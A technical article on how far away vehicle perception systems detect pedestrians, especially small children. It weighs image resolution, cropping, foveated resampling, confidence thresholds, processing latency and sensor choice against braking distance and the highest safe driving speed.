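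The best version of the detector was too slow for the small computer standing in for the car's own, so Hawlader and colleagues ran it on a data-centre machine and simulated a 5G link. The small version took 19.5 ms on the car's computer. Sending uncompressed images to the data centre and processing them there took 521.7 ms, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7.2 metres. High-quality JPEG compression cut this to 74.5 ms and left the pedestrian score at 0.80. Low-quality JPEG cut it to 33 ms, but the pedestrian score fell to 0.43 while the vehicle score stayed at 0.84. Compression therefore removes small people from the image first, much as shrinking does. The simulated car was also stationary and had a good connection, and a car needs its own detector for when the connection fails.

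### When a larger image pays for itself

Ghosh, Reddy and colleagues (2023) measured both sides of the trade-off in *Learned Two-Plane Perspective Prior based Image Resampling for Efficient Object Detection*, using one detector, Faster R-CNN, on real driving video. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows a method, described below, that enlarges the far part of the road in the image.

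| Input | Small objects | Medium | Large | Time per frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half size | 4.9 | 29.0 | 50.9 | 78 ms |
| Three-quarter size | 11.6 | 32.1 | 53.3 | 142 ms |
| Full size (1,920 × 1,200) | 16.8 | 34.8 | 53.6 | 220 ms |
| Half size, far road enlarged | 14.5 | 31.6 | 52.9 | 105 ms |

Going from half-size to full-size images more than tripled the score for small objects and barely changed it for large ones. But it added 142 ms to every frame, which delays the detection of near objects too.

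The running example shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels for the full-size image and 500 for the half-size image, and the detector finds every person who appears at least 30 pixels tall. The system starts processing each frame when it finishes the previous one, requires three detections in a row, and then needs another 0.5 seconds to reach full braking at 8 m/s². The car is travelling at 50 km/h.

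| | Half size | Full size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child reaches 30 pixels | 19 m | 38 m |
| Distance driven during three frames | 3.3 m | 9.2 m |
| Child in view from afar: confirmed at | 16 m | 29 m |
| Result | Hit at 25 km/h | Stops in time |
| Child appears 22 m away: confirmed at | 16 m | 13 m |
| Result | Hit at 25 km/h | Hit at 36 km/h |

For the child in view from afar, the full-size image gains 19 metres of range and loses 6 to the extra latency. For the child who steps out from behind parked cars 22 metres away, the half-size detector has to wait until they are 19 metres away, yet it still confirms them 3 metres earlier. The larger image is better only if the child comes into view beyond

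R + nvΔτ

where R is the detection range with the smaller image, n the number of frames required, v the speed and Δτ the extra time per frame. At 50 km/h, this break-even distance is 25 metres for the child and 35 for the adult. On an open road, the extra latency would cancel the whole gain in range for the child only at about 160 km/h.

Enlarging the image further eventually stops helping, because range grows in proportion to the focal length while the number of pixels to process grows with the square of the focal length. If processing time kept following the pattern in Ghosh and colleagues' three measurements, doubling the image again would bring a net gain of about 15 metres for the child, but doubling it once more would bring a net loss of about 18 metres.

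Those timings come from an old graphics card. *Edge-Assisted Lightweight Region-of-Interest Extraction and Transmission for Vehicle Perception* (2023) reports that a large YOLOv5 with a 1,280-pixel input took about 49 ms per image on a powerful desktop card. The 2026 roadside system in *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* runs a large YOLO11 at the same input size in 21 ms on a small embedded computer. If the detector keeps up with a camera's 30 frames a second at both input sizes, the larger size adds its extra processing time to the confirmation delay only once, rather than once for each frame needed. The trade-off is then much milder, although a car has to share its computer among several cameras.

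### Telephoto cameras and tiles

Doubling the focal length while keeping the same field of view takes four times as many pixels. Adding a telephoto camera with twice the focal length and the same number of pixels as the first only doubles the total, because it covers just the road ahead. In the telephoto image, the child reaches 30 pixels at 77 metres.

Some autonomous race cars use separate cameras for long range and for a wide view. *Accurate, Low-Latency Visual Perception for Autonomous Racing* (2020) describes a car that had to find landmarks 0.33 metres in size, and assumes that each needed 20 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that would limit the range to 16.5 metres. No single lens gave enough range and a wide enough view, so the team used a stereo camera for long range and a single camera for short range. The car in *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing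 Vehicles* (2024) has two narrow-lens cameras facing forward and four wider ones around it. The narrow ones detect other cars beyond the range of the lidar. Their distance estimates are poor beyond 100 metres, but the team judged a rough early measurement better than none.

A single high-resolution camera can achieve something similar if the software cuts its image into tiles and runs the detector on each at full resolution. Covering a 3,840 × 2,160 image with 640-pixel squares takes 24 tiles, even without overlap. Processing them one after another at 20 ms each would take almost half a second.

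Most of those tiles would contain sky, buildings or nearby road. On a flat road, with a camera 1.3 metres above the ground and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the feet of anyone more than 30 metres away are at most 43 pixels below the horizon, and an adult's head is at most 15 pixels above it. A strip 58 pixels high therefore contains every pedestrian beyond that distance. In practice, the strip needs a generous margin, because tilting the car by one degree moves the horizon by 17 pixels and hills move it further.

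A few well-placed crops can improve detection substantially. In *Bio-Inspired Foveated Technique for Augmented-Range Vehicle Detection Using Deep Neural Networks* (2019), running the detector on several crops instead of one whole image raised average precision for vehicles from 29.5% to 63.2%. The same vehicle can appear in more than one crop, so the software has to merge duplicate detections to avoid counting it twice. *An Efficient Wide-Range Pseudo-3D Vehicle Detection Using A Single Camera* (2023) describes a "double window" input, made from one 3,840 × 2,160 image, that lets a network with limited input resolution cover a wide range of distances.

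### Enlarging only the far road

Software can also shrink the image unevenly, so that the distant road keeps more of its pixels than the foreground does. *FOVEA* (2021) applied this to driving and more than doubled average precision for small objects on two datasets. It enlarged either the area near the horizon, where small objects usually appear, or the areas where the detector had found them in the previous frame. Relying on the previous frame does little for a child the detector hasn't found yet.

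Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by using the geometry of the road. Their software estimates the vanishing point, where the edges of the road appear to meet, and enlarges the image more towards it. With half-size images, this raised the score for small objects from 4.9 to 14.5, close to the 16.8 for full-size images, and took less than half as long as full-size processing. Over three frames, the extra 27 ms per frame adds about 1.1 metres to the distance a car travels at 50 km/h.

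The method also made tracks more continuous, which matters for confirmation. The share of objects tracked for at least 80% of their time in view rose from 31% to 38%. A simpler version that took only the road surface into account was slightly better for small objects but distorted tall, nearby ones. It scored 48.3 for large objects, compared with 50.9 for the ordinary half-size image.

The same trade-off appears at much longer range in *Telescope* (Ewen, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026), a detector for use on heavy trucks, which need 150 to 200 metres to stop from motorway speed when fully loaded. Enlarging the far region raised average precision beyond 250 metres from 0.29 to 0.33 but lowered it within 50 metres from 0.69 to 0.61. The overall score stayed at 0.50. *Telescope* reports a 76% improvement over the best earlier method beyond 250 metres, from 0.185 to 0.326, but about three-quarters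 of that gain came from a stronger image network and a better training procedure.

For automatic braking in a city, the loss within 50 metres would probably outweigh the gain, because a car at 50 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop. The gain matters more on a motorway, so a car could enlarge the far road only at high speed. Alternatively, it could also run the detector on the ordinary image, which would require more processing.

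### Finer feature maps

A detector can also make better use of the pixels it already receives by using a finer feature map. On a map reduced by a factor of 8, the child at 56 metres is less than one cell wide. At a factor of 4, the child is 5 cells tall and 1.4 wide, and so probably fills most of at least one cell.

The finer map, at a factor of 4, has four times as many cells as the next finest. For a 640 × 640 input, it adds 25,600 cells to the 8,400 in the usual three maps. The network therefore needs more computation and memory, and has more places to produce a false box. The finer map also comes from an earlier layer, which has had less processing and responds to simpler shapes. Feature pyramids reduce this weakness by passing information from the coarse maps back to the fine ones.

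Finer maps can't restore detail missing from the input image, and their results at long range are mixed. Ewen and colleagues tested QueryDet, which saves time by computing fine maps only where a coarse map shows a possible small object. It scored 0.20 between 150 and 250 metres, compared with 0.13 for a large YOLO11, but beyond 250 metres it scored 0.09, compared with 0.12 for YOLO11.

### Lower thresholds for people than for cars

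Lowering the confidence threshold takes no extra computation in the network itself. It makes sense to set it lower for people than for cars, because hitting a person at a given speed usually does more harm than hitting a car. Suppose an unnecessary response costs F and a missed object costs M. If the object is real with probability p, responding is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

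p > F/(F + M)

If missing a pedestrian is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should respond when the probability that a pedestrian is present reaches about 5%. If missing a car is 5 times as bad, the threshold is about 17%. These ratios are invented, and the calculation requires true probabilities, but detectors' confidence scores often aren't true probabilities. Engineers would have to calibrate the scores separately for each class, and preferably for each size.

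Lowering YOLOv12-X's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 would bring only a modest gain for an average pedestrian. If the model's detection rates in the EuroCity Persons test were per-frame probabilities, the wait for three detections in a row would shorten by 1.3 frames, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.6 metres. The gain could be larger for pedestrians smaller than those in the test, because more of their scores probably lie just below 0.5.

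A low detection threshold produces more false boxes, so it works best when a later stage adds up evidence over several frames. The roadside system uses a threshold of 0.1 for this reason. In simulation, it warned in 93.3% of the dangerous frames in which a pedestrian still had time to react, and gave no warning in 92.3% of the safe ones. That error rate may be acceptable for a bell and a flashing light, but it would be far too high for emergency braking. A car could use the low threshold to start tracking a possible child and require more evidence before braking hard.

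### Counting latency in the score

Ordinary benchmarks compare a detector's boxes with the image it processed, although the scene has changed by the time it finishes. Streaming evaluation compares the latest available boxes with the objects' current positions. For Ghosh and colleagues' half-size detector, counting latency this way lowered the overall score from 24.2 to 18.3 and the score for medium-sized objects from 29.0 to 15.0. The version that enlarges the far road lost less than one point despite taking longer per frame, so latency probably doesn't explain all of the half-size detector's drop.

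Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, extended this kind of evaluation to detectors that combine several cameras and earlier frames. They point out that the age of the newest available result can reach twice the processing time. If each frame takes 0.5 seconds to process, a result is 0.5 seconds old when it arrives and 1 second old when the next one replaces it.

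The detector StreamPETR scored 0.391 on a fast desktop card at 26 frames a second and 0.299 on an embedded computer at 2.1 frames a second. At the lower rate, a result can be 0.95 seconds old, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 13 metres. Peng and colleagues added a module that predicts where each object will have moved by the time the result is used, which raised the score on the embedded computer to 0.353. Running the network faster, at 3.4 frames a second, raised it only to 0.334. However, the module can only correct the positions of objects the system has already detected, so it can't make up for detecting a new pedestrian late.

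Better scheduling also helps detect new objects sooner. Jang and colleagues cut the delay of YOLO v3 from 1,070 to 261 ms without changing the network. At 50 km/h, a car travels 11 metres in the 809 ms saved. That saving is nearly six times the extra 142 ms that Ghosh and colleagues' detector needed for the full-size image. Jang and colleagues also cut the 99th-percentile delay (exceeded in only 1% of cases) by 67%, which matters because a crash can happen in one of the slow cases. An engineer who first removes a needless queue may therefore be able to use a larger image without a net increase in delay.

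#### Latency at a fixed camera

Latency reduces warning time even in the roadside system, where the camera doesn't move. Its developer simulated 24 encounters between cyclists and pedestrians with camera delays from 0 to 500 ms. The software compensated for the delay by assuming that each person's velocity stayed constant. The table shows the average time between the first warning and the cyclist's closest approach.

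| Camera delay | Average warning time |
| --- | --- |
| 0 ms | 3.3 s |
| 200 ms | 2.44 s |
| 500 ms | 1.95 s |

A distracted pedestrian takes about 1.87 seconds to react, so a delay of 500 ms leaves a margin of only 0.08 seconds. The warning time fell by more than the delay, probably because errors in the predicted positions also made the software slower to recognise that the two people were converging. Including acceleration in the prediction made every result worse because it amplified measurement noise.

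These averages don't show individual failures. Even with no camera delay, a cyclist who swerved at the last moment triggered the warning only at the point of closest approach. The developer also tuned the warning rules on the same 24 encounters, so results would probably be worse on real streets.

### Thermal cameras, lidar and radar

Thermal cameras can detect people in the dark without headlights. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) states that a network can classify a person who is about 20 pixels tall in a thermal image, because a warm body stands out from its background. By this rule, a 640 × 480 thermal camera can classify a 1.8 m pedestrian at 69 metres with a 50-degree lens and at 102 metres with a 32-degree lens. The paper's design pairs a narrow thermal camera for long range with a wide ordinary camera for low speeds.

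Arbez and colleagues provide the most recent comparison. On LLVIP, a set of mostly night-time surveillance images, a detector trained on the same set scored 0.96 for people with thermal images and only 0.54 with colour ones. That gap is weak evidence about the cameras, because a colour detector trained on four combined datasets, including LLVIP, scored 0.97. The four driving datasets are better evidence. After the combined training, thermal detectors scored 0.11 to 0.17 higher than colour detectors on all of them. The advantage shrinks in warm weather, when the surroundings approach body temperature. Two of the researchers work for Lynred, which makes thermal sensors.

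Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. It also measures distance directly, so it can't place a child too far away by assuming an adult's height. But small targets return few points. Lidar beams 0.1 degrees apart are 9 cm apart at 50 metres, where about 46 of them hit the child. At 100 metres, only about 12 do. Ewen and colleagues report that radar returns also become sparse and weak at long range, so they rely on cameras at that distance.

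Processing lidar data also takes considerable power. Henning, Buchholz and Dietmayer (2023), in *Advancing Frame-Dropping in Multi-Object Tracking-by-Detection Systems*, reduced this by skipping lidar frames. With one of their detectors, processing only one frame in ten cut power from 396 to 221 watts, but the tracking score fell from 74.9 to 42.8 and the system could be late to detect new objects. They then let a camera detector trigger extra lidar frames whenever it found something the tracker hadn't predicted, which raised the score to 52.0 and used 230 watts. Processing every fifth frame on a fixed schedule scored about the same, 53.1, but used 256 watts. The trigger ignored anything the camera placed more than 25 metres away, so it would not have helped with a distant child.

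Radar also works in the dark. But in the Tempe crash, radar detected the woman early and the car still didn't brake early. In Taylor's track tests, response times didn't differ consistently between cars with and without radar. An extra sensor shortens the delay only if the system can act on that sensor's data without waiting for the camera to confirm the object.

### The highest safe speed for a given range

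When the detector can't find people any farther away, the car can still drive more slowly. Let D be the distance at which the detector can first find a pedestrian, and t the total time from then until full braking, including confirmation. The car can stop if vt + v²/(2a) is no greater than D. Solving for v gives the highest speed at which it can do so:

v = a(√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

The table applies this to the adult and the child, again assuming that the detector finds people once they are 30 pixels tall. The 1-second delay includes about half a second for confirmation, roughly the time needed to get three detections in a row if the detector finds the person in half the frames. The deceleration is 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one.

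| Focal length | Delay | Adult, dry | Child, dry | Adult, wet | Child, wet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 pixels | 1.0 s | 54 km/h | 41 km/h | 46 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 1,000 pixels | 1.0 s | 85 km/h | 65 km/h | 71 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 1,000 pixels | 0.5 s | 97 km/h | 76 km/h | 78 km/h | 62 km/h |
| 2,000 pixels | 1.0 s | 129 km/h | 101 km/h | 106 km/h | 83 km/h |

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a delay of 1 second, driving at 85 km/h on a dry road is safe for the adult, but the limit for the child is 65 km/h. Doubling the focal length raises the child's limit by 36 km/h, while halving the delay raises it by 11 km/h. A driverless car can keep to such a limit by slowing down whenever its detection range shrinks, for example in fog, whereas with AEB the driver normally chooses the speed.

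The limit is much lower where parked cars could hide a child. In the US test, the child is in view for 1.6 seconds before impact whatever the car's speed, because that is how long they take to walk into its path. The car can then stop from a speed of at most 2a(1.6 − t), which on a dry road is about 34 km/h with a 1-second delay and 62 km/h with a 0.5-second delay. Doubling the focal length would not change either figure, because the child is already well over 30 pixels tall when they come into view.
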